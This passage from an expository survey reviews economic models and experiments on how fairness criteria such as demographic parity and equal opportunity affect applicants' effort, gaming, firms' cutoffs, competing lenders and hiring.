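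*A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (Gu and Norman, 2020) describes a different mechanism that makes parity effective. Each worker's qualification is fixed from the start, and the same share of both groups is qualified. Qualified workers decide whether to take a low-paid job or stay unemployed and wait for a high-paid one. If many qualified women take low-paid jobs, a smaller share of the women still looking for work is qualified. High-paying firms then set a stricter standard for women, which makes waiting less attractive and leads qualified women to keep taking low-paid jobs.

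In one of their numerical examples, 25% of all workers are qualified. With a single group, the only equilibrium is one in which qualified workers always wait. Their chance of a high-paid offer is about 26% in each period, above the 18% needed to make waiting worthwhile. When the same workers belong to two equally large groups that firms can tell apart, there are also unequal equilibria. Both groups search in the same market, so if men are pickier, high-paying firms can become more common, and women can offset this by being less picky. In Coate and Loury's game, by contrast, identical groups can end up with different outcomes only if a single group has more than one equilibrium.

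Gu and Norman show that requiring high-paying firms to hire men and women in proportion to their numbers removes every unequal equilibrium. If fewer of the women looking for work were qualified, firms could meet the quota only by setting a lower standard for women. Qualified women would then have a better chance of a high-paid job than qualified men, and so more reason to wait for one. That contradicts the assumption that fewer of them remained in the pool. Skills are fixed in the model, so the lower standard can't discourage anyone from gaining them.

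They compare long-run states and did not work out how the market would move from one to the other. Removing unequal equilibria also does not by itself show that total welfare rises. The qualification gap can miss disparity, too. It is zero in the model's unequal equilibria because equal shares of men and women are qualified, even though women get fewer of the good jobs.

### What applicants know

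A fairness criterion can change effort only if applicants learn that their chances have changed. Suppose both groups take the same test, the firm loses 2 on each unqualified acceptance, and 40% of the minority qualify at the start. If minority applicants do not hear about a new criterion, they continue to expect the strict standard, and 40% still qualify whatever the firm does.

| Criterion | Minority qualified if they know | Welfare per member | Minority qualified if they don't know | Welfare per member |
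|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | 40% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 1.065 | 40% | 0.54 |
| Demographic parity | 30% | 0.065 | 40% | 0.33 |

Equal opportunity loses most of its benefit if applicants don't know about it, because much of that benefit comes from additional effort. Parity reduces the reward for effort, so it does less damage when applicants are unaware of it, and it then ranks above having no constraint instead of below. This advantage would probably not last, since applicants would notice that people who failed the test were getting in.

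Lv and colleagues argue that both full disclosure and secrecy have drawbacks. If an institution publishes its fairness constraint, members of the advantaged group can adapt to it so well that the acceptance gap ends up larger than with no constraint, which is called fairness reversal. If the institution keeps the constraint secret, qualified people adapt to the wrong rule. Lv and colleagues measure welfare by the number of qualified people accepted, and they prove that secrecy always lowers it. In the running example, however, secrecy raises that number from 30 per 100 minority applicants under public parity to 40 under secret parity. The results differ because the applicants in Lv and colleagues' model mainly adjust their features to pass, while those in the example decide whether to become qualified.

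Lv and colleagues propose disclosing a list of possible constraints without saying which one applies. An applicant might begin by giving equal weight to no constraint, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. In each round, the applicant makes the changes that seem most worthwhile given those beliefs, sees the decision, and gives more weight to the constraints that would have made that decision likely. Lv and colleagues prove that this leads to a smaller gap between groups than full disclosure and higher welfare than secrecy, even after subtracting what applicants spend on those changes.

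The first advantage may be temporary, because they also prove that applicants eventually become almost certain which constraint applies, and by then know nearly as much as they would under full disclosure. The results by round are consistent with this. Between the 5th and 40th rounds, the share of qualified people accepted rose from 54.5% to 57.3% among the slowest learners and from 56.1% to 59.7% among the fastest. The acceptance gap grew too, from 17.0 to 18.8 points among the slowest and from 18.2 to 19.6 among the fastest. In the main experiments, the gap still stayed below its level under full disclosure for all 40 rounds. Few people apply for the same job or loan 40 times, so in practice most applicants would have to learn from others in their group, and groups with few successful applicants would have the least to learn from.

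## How gaming, limited places and competing employers change the ranking

Applicants who learn what a firm looks for can use that knowledge to become qualified, or only to look qualified. A student can study for an exam or pay someone else to sit it. The running example has so far left out gaming, which raises an applicant's signal without changing their chance of failing.

Suppose anyone can pay 0.6 to guarantee an unclear result on the three-result test. Effort costs still range from 0 to 1, and the firm gains 1 on a qualified applicant and loses 2 on an unqualified one. If the firm accepts unclear results, someone with an effort cost of 0.8 can expect 0.3 from doing nothing, 0.2 from effort and 0.4 from gaming. People with effort costs below 0.6 become qualified, and everyone else games. Among 100 applicants, 36 qualified and 40 unqualified people then have unclear results. The firm would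 lose 44 by accepting them all, so the 70% equilibrium no longer exists.

The 40% equilibrium still exists, because nobody games to get an unclear result that the firm will reject. In another equilibrium, the firm accepts six in seven unclear results at random. About 66% of applicants become qualified, 13% game, and welfare is 0.74 per applicant, compared with 1.065 when gaming is impossible. If the firm committed to accepting slightly fewer than six in seven, nobody would have a reason to game. Its profit would rise from 0.26 to 0.42 per applicant, applicants would be about as well off, and welfare would rise to 0.90.

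These results depend on the cost of gaming. Above 0.7, gaming is never worthwhile and nothing changes. Below about 0.23, only the 40% equilibrium remains. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh give the example of a generative AI tool that solves basic homework problems equally well for prepared and unprepared students. Such a tool could make the signal useless for telling who is qualified, and the harm would be stricter standards and less effort, even if few people gamed.

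### Who improves and who games

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, each applicant starts with a score and the firm announces a cutoff. Applicants can do nothing, game the score, or improve. Gaming and improvement both raise the score by an uncertain amount. Improvement costs more but tends to add more, and it makes an unqualified person qualified. Applicants respond in one of three patterns, depending on the cost of improvement.

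| Cost of improvement | What applicants do, from the lowest scores up to the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing, then improve, then game |
| Moderate | Nothing, then game, then improve, then game |
| High | Nothing, then game |

People just below the cutoff always game, because a small increase is enough for them. For credit scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that gaming costs 0.2 of the value of a loan and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to the score. They assume that improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for an unqualified person. If the cutoff is 0.6, someone with a score of 0.55 is sure to pass either way, so they choose gaming and save 0.1. For someone at 0.3, gaming works only about 38% of the time, while improvement is certain to work. People switch from improving to gaming at a score of about 0.485.

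If the firm lowers the cutoff to 0.4, people between 0.4 and 0.6 get in without doing anything, and those just below 0.4 now game instead of improving. A fairness criterion that lowers the cutoff for a disadvantaged group can therefore reduce improvement in that group. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove this for cases where improvement takes little effort and the cutoffs lie in a range where raising them encourages improvement. The lower cutoff also leads more of the group's unqualified members to game. The advantaged group faces a higher cutoff and improves more.

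A firm that anticipates these responses generally sets higher cutoffs for everyone, which leads more people to improve. The higher cutoffs also burden qualified people whose scores now fall short, because they have to improve or game the score to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures this burden.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's proof about fairness criteria applies whether or not the firm anticipates gaming, but in their simulations the size of the effect depends heavily on whether it does. They used credit-score data in which 34% of Black and 76% of white applicants are qualified at the start, and gave both groups the same costs. When the firm ignored applicants' responses, both demographic parity and equal opportunity reduced the share of Black applicants who ended up qualified. Under demographic parity, this firm lowered the cutoff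 for Black applicants sharply, so many were accepted without changing anything and others got in by gaming. A firm that anticipated the responses lowered the cutoff only slightly, because it expected improvement to close much of the acceptance gap. Both groups ended up better qualified under that firm, with or without a fairness criterion.

The simulation probably makes improvement look too powerful. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that actions such as paying on time raise a credit score by 45 to 85 points. American scores usually run from 300 to 850, so 85 points is about 15% of the range, but in the simulation it is 85%. One round of improvement can therefore raise almost anyone above the cutoff. With realistic increases, a firm could rely much less on improvement to meet demographic parity. The results report profit, cutoffs and qualification rates, but not total social welfare.

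### Rewarding effort also rewards gaming

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues treat gaming as imitation in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*. An unqualified applicant can pay for a score drawn from the same distribution as qualified people's scores, for instance by hiring a capable person to take the exam. This raises their chance of acceptance from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, the same increase that effort produces in Komiyama and Shimao's game. The cutoff that gives the largest reward for effort therefore also gives the largest reward for gaming, and applicants who want the reward will choose whichever is less burdensome.

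A firm can discourage gaming by moving its cutoff away from that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the firm's gains and losses are equal, it becomes stricter with a mostly unqualified group and more lenient with a mostly qualified one, which can widen the gap between them. In their simulation with credit scores, the acceptance gap between white and Black applicants grew from 45 to 61 points when the firm anticipated gaming, and to 68 points if gaming was also easier for Black applicants. In a model with real effort, moving the cutoff this way would discourage effort as well. Their model leaves out this effect because nobody in it can become qualified.

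In this model, fairness criteria can encourage gaming in both groups, discourage it in both, or encourage it in one and discourage it in the other, depending on whether each group's cutoff lies above or below the point of greatest reward. With the credit data, the criteria could lead Black and Hispanic applicants to game more. For white and Asian applicants, demographic parity and equal opportunity could have opposite effects.

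A fairness criterion can even raise the profit of a firm that ignores gaming, because it may happen to move the cutoffs in the direction the firm would have chosen if it had anticipated gaming. In one simulated case, equal opportunity raised the firm's average gain on Asian applicants from 0.181 to 0.201 and left its gain on white applicants almost unchanged.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

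The firm in Coate and Loury's game can accept as many applicants as it likes, but a medical school has a fixed number of places. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* models a school that selects a fixed share of candidates, so when one candidate makes more effort, the others are less likely to get in. This model has only one equilibrium, in which two groups with the same costs and equally noisy assessments do equally well. The self-confirming gaps that Coate and Loury studied therefore cannot arise between such groups.

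Candidates choose how much effort to make, and effort *m* costs *Cm*²/2. If a place is worth *S* and the bar is at θ, reaching it is worthwhile as long as *S* is greater than *C*θ²/2, which means that candidates give up once θ exceeds

√(2*S*/*C*).

This formula becomes accurate when *S* is large, because luck then matters little compared with effort. A group with higher costs gives up at a lower bar and gets fewer places, however noisy the school's information about either group. If costs are equal, the group that is harder to assess makes more effort and gets more places. When rewards are small and places are few, that group does worse instead, as it does in models where nobody adjusts their effort.

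Demographic parity can raise the average quality of the people selected. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 50 places, each worth 50 units. Thirty of them have a *C* of 1, so they give up if the bar is above 10. The other 70 have a *C* of 4, so they give up if it is above 5.

| | No constraint | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost candidates selected | 30, with effort 5 | 15, with effort 10 |
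| High-cost candidates selected | 20, with effort 5 | 35, with effort 5 |
| Average quality of those selected | 5 | 6.5 |
| Value of the places to candidates | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Effort costs | 1,375 | 2,500 |
| Candidates' net gain | 1,125 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the low-cost candidates can be sure of a place by matching what high-cost candidates are willing to do. Parity leaves only 15 places for the 30 low-cost candidates, so they compete with one another until a place is barely worth the effort. Quality rises by 30%. This is possible because there are more places in total than low-cost candidates. If 60 of the 100 candidates had low costs, they would compete with one another even without parity, and parity would lower average quality from 10 to 8.

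The paper measures the quality of the candidates selected, and social welfare can move in the opposite direction. In the example, parity adds 75 units of quality but eliminates the candidates' net gain of 1,125. Welfare therefore rises only if each unit of quality is worth more than 15 to the school or the public. High-cost candidates get 15 more places but gain nothing as a group, because the effort they put in offsets the full value of those places.

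Candidates may also make more effort than they would in equilibrium. In simulations where candidates responded only to the previous year's bar, effort rose until one group gave up, then the other group did too, and the cycle began again. Average effort in both groups was well above equilibrium. When candidates responded to the bars from all earlier years, average effort approached equilibrium.

### When one group gains from another's disadvantage

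Limited places make candidates rivals, and wages can too, even when employers can hire as many people as they like. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, study employers who need workers for a simple task and for a complex task that only qualified workers can do. Each task pays what an additional worker adds to output, so as more people qualify, pay falls in the complex task and rises in the simple one. When more members of one group qualify, members of the other group therefore have less reason to become qualified.

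Two identical groups can end up unequal in this model even if a group on its own would have only one equilibrium. In Moro and Norman's main numerical example, groups B and W are the same size, and the signal is right two-thirds of the time.

| | Unequal equilibrium, group B | Unequal equilibrium, group W | Equal equilibrium, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 10% | 55% | 27% |
| Wage with a high signal | 0.307 | 0.576 | 0.380 |
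| Wage with a low signal | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.279 |
| Average welfare | 0.309 | 0.416 | 0.320 |

Moving to the equal equilibrium would raise the average welfare of group B by 0.011 and lower that of W by 0.096. Members of B lose little from inequality here because the simple task pays 10% more when so many members of W do the complex one. Unlike in Coate and Loury's game, B cannot escape the inequality by changing its own expectations, because its weak incentives result from W's high qualification rate.

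The colour-blind rule did well in the running example but now ranks below the no-constraint rule, much as equal treatment did for Norman's planner. If employers had to ignore group membership, only the equal equilibrium would remain, and average welfare would fall by 12%, from 0.3625 to 0.320. Giving extra weight to the worse-off would reverse this ranking only if the weight were large. When the alpha-fair welfare function is applied to the two groups' averages, it ranks the equal equilibrium higher only if α is above about 20, compared with the common benchmark of 1.

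In another of their examples, costs are so high that nobody would become qualified under equal treatment. Production requires both tasks, so nothing would be produced, and even the disadvantaged group is better off with inequality.

Moro and Norman use the conflict of interest to explain why dominant groups have passed laws to exclude others from good jobs. A dominant group would have no reason to pass such laws if it had nothing to lose from equality. In the main example, employers start hiring members of B for the complex task if W makes up less than about 21% of the population, because qualified workers are then scarce. A small group in power therefore needs a law to keep its advantage, which is largest per member when the group is small.

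### A firm that chooses how accurate to be

Every comparison so far has taken the accuracy of the firm's signal as given, but a firm pays for accuracy by collecting data and improving its models, and a fairness criterion can change how much it is willing to spend. *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2019) compares equal opportunity with a rule that uses the same cutoff for everyone. In its model, spending more on the algorithm makes it better at telling qualified from unqualified applicants in both groups, but always by less in the protected group.

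Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the firm gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and loses 1.6 from accepting an unqualified one. At accuracy *s*, qualified members of the regular group have scores spread evenly between *s* and 1, and unqualified members between 0 and 1 − *s*. In the protected group, the same algorithm separates people only 80% as far. The algorithm costs 0.373 × *s*/(1 − *s*) per applicant, and acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant.

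| | One cutoff for everyone | Equal opportunity, same algorithm | Equal opportunity, firm chooses its spending again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *s* | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| True positive rate, regular group | 88% | 88% | 41% |
| True positive rate, protected group | 75% | 88% | 41% |
| False positive rate, protected group | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Firm's profit per applicant | 0.019 | −0.001 | 0.009 |
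| Social welfare per applicant | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

With the algorithm held fixed, equal opportunity raises the protected group's true positive rate by 13 points and increases welfare without making anyone in the regular group worse off. But the firm no longer makes a profit at that level of spending on the algorithm. Equal opportunity makes it set a lower cutoff for the protected group, whose scores are less reliable, so it gains less from each improvement in accuracy. It therefore spends less, becomes less certain about everyone, and raises both cutoffs. The two groups' true positive rates are still equal, but the firm accepts fewer than half of the qualified people in each group.

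Fu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity always reduces spending on accuracy in their model. The regular group's true positive rate and the firm's profit both fall. Qualified members of the protected group are also worse off if the firm's loss from accepting an unqualified applicant is large enough. In the example, they are worse off when that loss is more than about 1.23 times the firm's gain, if *s* cannot exceed 0.5, where the algorithm separates the regular group perfectly. The same argument applies to any criterion that makes the firm set a lower cutoff for the protected group.

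The result depends on the firm having only one kind of spending. A firm that could pay for better data on the protected group alone might spend more on it under equal opportunity, because mistakes there would cost the firm more. Many firms also buy their scores from outside suppliers, who may have other customers and other reasons to improve the scores. Fu and colleagues tested whether algorithms are less accurate for some groups. On a lending platform, for example, their best model predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. They did not test whether a fairness criterion makes firms spend less.

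Applicants' effort could change the result in either direction. A less accurate signal weakens the incentive to become qualified, which would add to the loss. But equal opportunity raised the minority's effort in the running example, and more qualified applicants would help the firm. In a case where equal opportunity raises the protected group's qualification rate to match the regular group's, Fu and colleagues found that the firm still spent less on accuracy than under a common cutoff.

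### Several lenders

Regulators usually apply a fairness criterion to one firm at a time, although applicants can apply to several. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, ask whether qualified people in different groups have the same chance of getting at least one loan offer. In their main example, two lenders each satisfy equal opportunity because they wrongly reject the same share β of qualified applicants in each group.

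For one group, the lenders trained separate models on separate data, so their mistakes are unrelated. A qualified applicant gets no offer only if both lenders make a mistake, which happens with probability β². For the other group, both lenders bought the same model from an outside supplier, so anyone rejected by one is rejected by the other. The gap between the groups is

β − β² = β(1 − β).

If β is 20%, 96% of qualified people in the group with separate models get an offer, but only 80% in the group with the shared model. This 16-point gap arises even though neither lender has a gap of its own. A similar gap arises if both lenders serve everyone in one group but each reaches only part of the other.

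Making each lender satisfy equal opportunity can also create a gap between groups in the chance of getting at least one offer. In another example, both lenders wrongly reject the same 10% of qualified people in one group. In the other group, each lender wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people, and half of the people rejected by one lender are also rejected by the other. Qualified people in both groups therefore have a 90% chance of at least one offer. To satisfy equal opportunity, each lender then accepts at random half of the qualified people it had been rejecting in the second group. If the lenders do this independently, the chance of at least one offer rises to 97.5% in that group and stays at 90% in the first.

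This new gap makes no qualified applicant worse off. Gradwohl and colleagues also give an example where a correction does harm. One lender serves both groups, and a second lender with perfect information serves only one. The first lender makes mistakes only about people whom the second would accept anyway. Equal opportunity can lead it to make the same share of mistakes in the other group, whose members cannot borrow elsewhere. The gap between groups grows from zero in both examples, but qualified borrowers gain in the first and lose in the second.

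The gap between the groups also depends on how much a second offer is worth to a borrower, who can then choose the lower interest rate. If two offers are worth twice as much as one, the gap in the shared-model example disappears. If they are worth more, the group with the shared model does better on average, because its members get either two offers or none.

Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often such problems occur, using records of about 890,000 loans from the platform Lending Club. The data did not include race or sex, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, they trained pairs of simple models to predict repayment and adjusted each one to satisfy equal opportunity. With 100,000 training examples, the gap across the two lenders grew in 30%, 16% and 17% of runs. With 300, it grew in more than three-quarters of runs in each experiment.

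These figures show how often the gap grew but don't measure the size of the increase. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the adjustment reduced one lender's gap from 0.6 to 0.4 points and the other's from 3.4 to 1.0, while the combined gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 points. An increase of less than half a point would matter little to borrowers. The experiments also do not measure welfare or let borrowers respond.

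Separate assessments can also affect effort. Suppose an applicant in the running example can apply to two firms and needs only one acceptance. If both firms use the same test result and accept only passes, the reward for effort is 0.4, as before. If each firm runs its own test, a qualified person has a 64% chance of passing at least one, so the reward rises to 0.64. But if both firms also accept unclear results, separate tests lower the reward from 0.7 to 0.49, because unqualified people get a second chance to be accepted. Sharing a score therefore weakens incentives under a strict standard and strengthens them under a lenient one.

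### Many firms using one score

A shared score can also reduce the number of people hired, because it leads firms to pursue the same applicants. Baek and colleagues study firms that can interview only a limited share of applicants and all see the same score, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone who passes one interview would pass both. Together, the firms hire 18 people per 100 applicants if both interview the top 20%, but 32 if they divide the top 40% between them.

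Dividing the applicants is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by interviewing someone the other is already interviewing. With very many firms of the same size, hires rise from 18 to nearly 50 per 100 applicants if the firms take account of one another. In every case that Baek and colleagues calculated, a central planner's total was less than 15% higher than the equilibrium total.

To reach this equilibrium, firms need to know how many other firms are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that even in a simple case, a firm might need hundreds of observations to infer this number from its own hiring, so they recommend that hiring platforms publish it.

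Their model has no groups, but it poses a problem for criteria applied to one firm at a time. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each. The top score band holds 30 people from A and 10 from B, and the next band holds 10 from A and 30 from B. If each of two firms interviews one band, each has a 20-point gap in interview rates. A regulator who checked the firms separately would find two violations, even though 40 people from each group get an interview. The firms could comply without changing who gets an interview if each took half of both bands, but only if they could coordinate.

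The changes to the game bear on different criteria.

| Changed assumption | Changed result | Criterion affected |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants can game the signal | A lower cutoff can replace improvement with gaming, especially if the firm ignores applicants' responses | Demographic parity most, equal opportunity less |
| The firm adjusts its cutoffs to discourage gaming | The acceptance gap can widen | No-constraint rule |
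| The number of places is fixed | Equal acceptance rates can raise the quality of those selected while using up candidates' gains in effort | Demographic parity |
| Wages depend on how many people qualify in both groups | Equal treatment can lower average welfare, and the favoured group loses | Colour-blind rule |
| The firm chooses how much to spend on accuracy | Spending falls, and both groups' true positive rates can fall | Equal opportunity, and other criteria that lower the protected group's cutoff |
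| Applicants can approach several firms | Equality at each firm does not ensure equality across the market | Equal opportunity |
| Firms with limited interviews share one score | Firms that all pursue the top scorers hire far fewer people | Any criterion applied to each firm separately |

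## Experiments and field studies of how people respond

Every ranking so far depends on how people respond to a rule. The models predict that applicants put in more effort when the reward rises, and that firms revise their opinion of a group as they gain experience with it. They also predict that demographic parity ends a negative stereotype in some markets and leads to a patronizing equilibrium in others. Researchers can test these predictions in a laboratory, where they set the cost of effort and can see who puts it in.

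### Parity in a laboratory version of the game

In *Experimenting with affirmative action* (2008), Kidd, Carlin and Pot had people play the workers in Coate and Loury's game while a computer played the employers. The players' behaviour matched most features of the predicted outcome when the model predicted that parity would end the stereotype, but did not match when it predicted a patronizing equilibrium. In a working paper on the same experiment, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (2007), they wrote that too many people had made the effort to qualify. They attributed this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome compared with a likely one. In the patronizing equilibrium a qualified worker is sure to get the better job, which may attract people for whom the effort is not worthwhile.

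Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, ran an extended version of the experiment with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. They added a case in which parity should reduce effort, and they also studied the effect of removing the parity rule. The students played members of the disadvantaged group, and a computer simulated the other group and the employers. In each round, players learned their cost of effort, a random number from 0 to 100 points, and decided whether to make the effort. They then took a test with three possible results, and the better job paid 100 points more than the simple one. They played 10 rounds without parity, 15 with it and 10 more without it, not counting practice rounds.

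Thirty students played each of three versions, which differed in the groups' predicted starting rates. The table shows the share of players who made the effort, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Predicted starting rates (advantaged / disadvantaged) | Before parity | Under parity | After parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| 80% / 10% | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
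| 80% / 40% | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Effort followed the reward, but less closely than the model assumes. Before parity, effort was worth 40 points in the last version and 10 in the other two. The model predicts that this 30-point difference would change the share of players who made the effort by 30 percentage points, but the share changed by about 16. After parity, a difference of the same size changed the share by about 17 percentage points. Players were less likely to make the effort when their cost was higher, but they had no sharp cutoff between costs they accepted and costs they refused.

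They also made too much effort in every cell of the table, by 8 to 35 points. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may try harder when they know someone is watching, or whenever their situation changes. Effort rose after five of the six rule changes, but the increases tended to fade.

If people make more effort than the models predict, they could undermine the stereotype without any policy. In the first version, 45% of players made the effort before parity, compared with 40% of the simulated advantaged group. A real employer who noticed this would have had no reason to treat the players' group more strictly, but the program kept the employers' standard fixed at that stage. In the running example, a group expected to settle at 40% would need to exceed that rate by only slightly more than 10 points for the firm to start accepting its unclear results. If people outside the laboratory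 exceed the predicted effort by as much as these students did, low equilibria are less stable than the models imply.

The evidence that parity discourages effort is mixed. In the last version, the share of players who made the effort fell, as the model predicts, from 63% in the final three rounds before parity to 38% in the final three rounds under it, then rose to 50% in the final three rounds after it. But parity had no significant effect once Feltovich and colleagues adjusted for differences in costs and for a general decline in effort over time. Their finding that parity raised effort in the first version also depends on that adjustment, because the rate in the final three rounds was 43% both before parity and under it. Nobody played all the rounds without parity, so it is hard to tell how much effort would have declined anyway.

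Part of the excess effort under parity was a sensible response to the computer program, which updated the employers' beliefs each round to match the players' effort. If 38% of players made the effort, the employers had to accept fewer people who failed than at the predicted 20%. The reward was then about 26 points instead of 20, so the excess was closer to 12 percentage points than to 18.

### Human firms and slow-changing beliefs

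Experiments with computerized employers cannot show how real employers form beliefs. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) had people play both workers and firms, with 268 participants in 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine. Each worker decides whether to train while a firm simultaneously decides whether to hire that worker. The firm sees the worker's colour, green or purple, but no test result. It gains 400 tokens from hiring a trained worker and loses 800 from hiring an untrained one, so, like the firm in the running example, it needs at least a two-thirds chance that the worker is trained for hiring to be worthwhile. Training raises the worker's payoff by 200 tokens if the firm hires and lowers it by 400 if it does not.

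A patronizing equilibrium cannot arise in this game, because a worker who is sure of being hired always does better by training. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can change firms' beliefs, but not whether a lower standard weakens the incentive to train.

For the first ten rounds, training was so expensive for purple workers that it never paid. Dianat and colleagues then made the costs equal, but firms continued to hire fewer purple workers, and in most sessions purple workers continued to train less. Next, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. The subsidy's size and duration varied between sessions, and the last ten rounds had no subsidy. The table shows the share of green and purple workers that firms hired after costs became equal.

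| Subsidy per purple worker hired | Before (green / purple) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 89% / 52% | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 90% / 54% | 72% / 86% | 78% / 52% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | 83% / 63% | 69% / 85% | 71% / 63% |

The subsidies removed purple workers' disadvantage while they were in place, but most of it returned after the subsidies ended. Even a subsidy of 900 tokens, enough to make hiring profitable whether or not the worker had trained, had no lasting effect.

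Beliefs explain much of this. In every round, participants estimated how likely their partner was to have trained or hired, and they could earn more by stating their true belief. In 85% of cases, their decisions were the best ones given those beliefs. A subsidy of 200 tokens lowers how likely a worker must be to have trained for hiring to be worthwhile, from two-thirds to one-half, so firms could start hiring purple workers without becoming much more confident that they had trained. Firms' beliefs would have justified hiring a purple worker even without the money in only 42% of matches during the small 10-round subsidy and 47% during the large one, compared with 67% during the 20-round subsidy.

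The experiment's design may have slowed the change in beliefs. Participants saw each colour's average training rate over all previous rounds, including rounds when purple workers could not profit from training. By the end of the small 10-round subsidy, 65% of purple workers were training, but the displayed average was only about 41%. After 20 rounds, it was about 64%. Firms' estimates were higher than the displayed average, but showing only recent rates might have changed their beliefs sooner. A lender whose classifier learns from many years of records could have the same problem.

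The hiring gap also closed partly because firms hired fewer green workers. Under the small 10-round subsidy, it fell from 37 points to 3, as firms hired 18 points more purple workers and 16 points fewer green ones. The 20-round subsidy seems to have had a more lasting effect, with a gap of 20 points before it and 8 afterwards. That drop came entirely from hiring fewer green workers, since firms hired 63% of purple workers both before and after. Hiring may have been declining for other reasons, in which case the subsidy did help purple workers, but this can't be tested because every session included a subsidy.

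Dianat and colleagues do not report total welfare, but it can be roughly estimated from their hiring rates, training rates and payoffs. Assuming that workers' and firms' choices were unrelated within each pair, and counting the subsidy as a transfer, the small 10-round subsidy lowered the average total payoff per pair from about 2,628 tokens to 2,598. Pairs with a purple worker gained about 183 tokens, while pairs with a green worker lost about 243. The 20-round subsidy raised the average from about 2,691 to 2,747. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, so a hiring gap can almost disappear without a clear gain in welfare.

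Competition between workers could worsen statistical discrimination. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, based on Coate and Loury's model, in which such discrimination emerged more easily when workers competed.

### Cashiers and biased managers

In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) found that managers' low opinions of workers can reduce the workers' performance. They studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. The cashiers could not choose their shifts, and a computer program set their schedules, so the manager each one worked with on a given day was close to random. The managers took an Implicit Association Test, which uses the speed of sorting words to measure how readily someone connects two ideas, in this case North African names and poor work.

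Glover and colleagues compared how much minority and other cashiers' performance changed under managers who scored as biased, since such managers might simply be worse managers. Minority cashiers, identified by their North African or Sub-Saharan African names, were absent more often when they were scheduled to work with a biased manager. They also spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. As a result, they earned an estimated 2.5% less.

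Across all days, minority cashiers served about 2% more customers than other cashiers, a difference that could be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, they served 9% more. The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile overall but at the 79th on those days.

The cause appears to be neglect more than hostility. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, but did not say that these managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. Cashiers in general worked better under managers they remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Only half the people surveyed responded, so this explanation is less certain than the effect.

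Unlike the workers in Coate and Loury's game, the cashiers already had the job, and their effort changed from day to day. The result is still relevant to the colour-blind rule, because the chain uses absences and scanning speed, along with managers' opinions, to decide which new cashiers receive a longer contract (30% to 40% do). If the chain judged every record by one standard, regardless of origin, cashiers who had worked more often with biased managers would still be at a disadvantage.

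Glover and colleagues also infer that the chain holds minority applicants to a higher standard, because those it hires perform as well as other workers on average even though biased managers harm their performance. They did not observe the hiring decisions. The managers took the test an average of about 17 months after the period studied, but most had worked in their store for over ten years, so a few new cashiers are unlikely to have shaped their scores.

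### Reserved prizes in a mathematics contest

A contest among American schoolchildren tested demographic parity more directly. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2016), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, studied 992 pupils in Utah who took a national mathematics exam. The disadvantaged group was the fifth and seventh graders, who had studied a year less mathematics than their rivals in the sixth and eighth grades. The pupils took a practice test and then had ten days to prepare for the real exam. The researchers gave them a website with practice problems and recorded how they used it.

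Some pupils competed under a colour-blind rule, in which the best 30% across two neighbouring grades won between $4 and $34. For the others, the researchers reserved a proportional share of the prizes for each grade, so the best 30% of each grade won. If practice scores followed a bell curve, the reservation lowered the score needed to win by about one question out of 25 for seventh-graders and raised it by about half a question for eighth-graders.

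Reserved prizes led the younger pupils to study more. The share who used the website rose from about 7% to 16%, and the average time they spent on it rose from about 3 minutes to 8.5. Their exam scores rose by 0.6 questions, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Older pupils' study time and scores did not fall significantly. On the practice test, the score gap between seventh- and eighth-graders was 0.50 standard deviations in the colour-blind group and 0.44 in the reserved-prize group. On the exam, the gaps were 0.37 and 0.09.

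Among the seventh-graders the rule favoured, those in the middle of the ability range improved most, while the most able did slightly worse under it, since they could now win with less work. *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, the version published in 2022, reports the same pattern.

Parity had this effect because, as in the earlier model of a school with limited places, pupils still had to beat others in their own group. *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2020), a companion paper on the theory, attributes the gain to a weaker discouragement effect, meaning that fewer people are so far behind their rivals that they give up.

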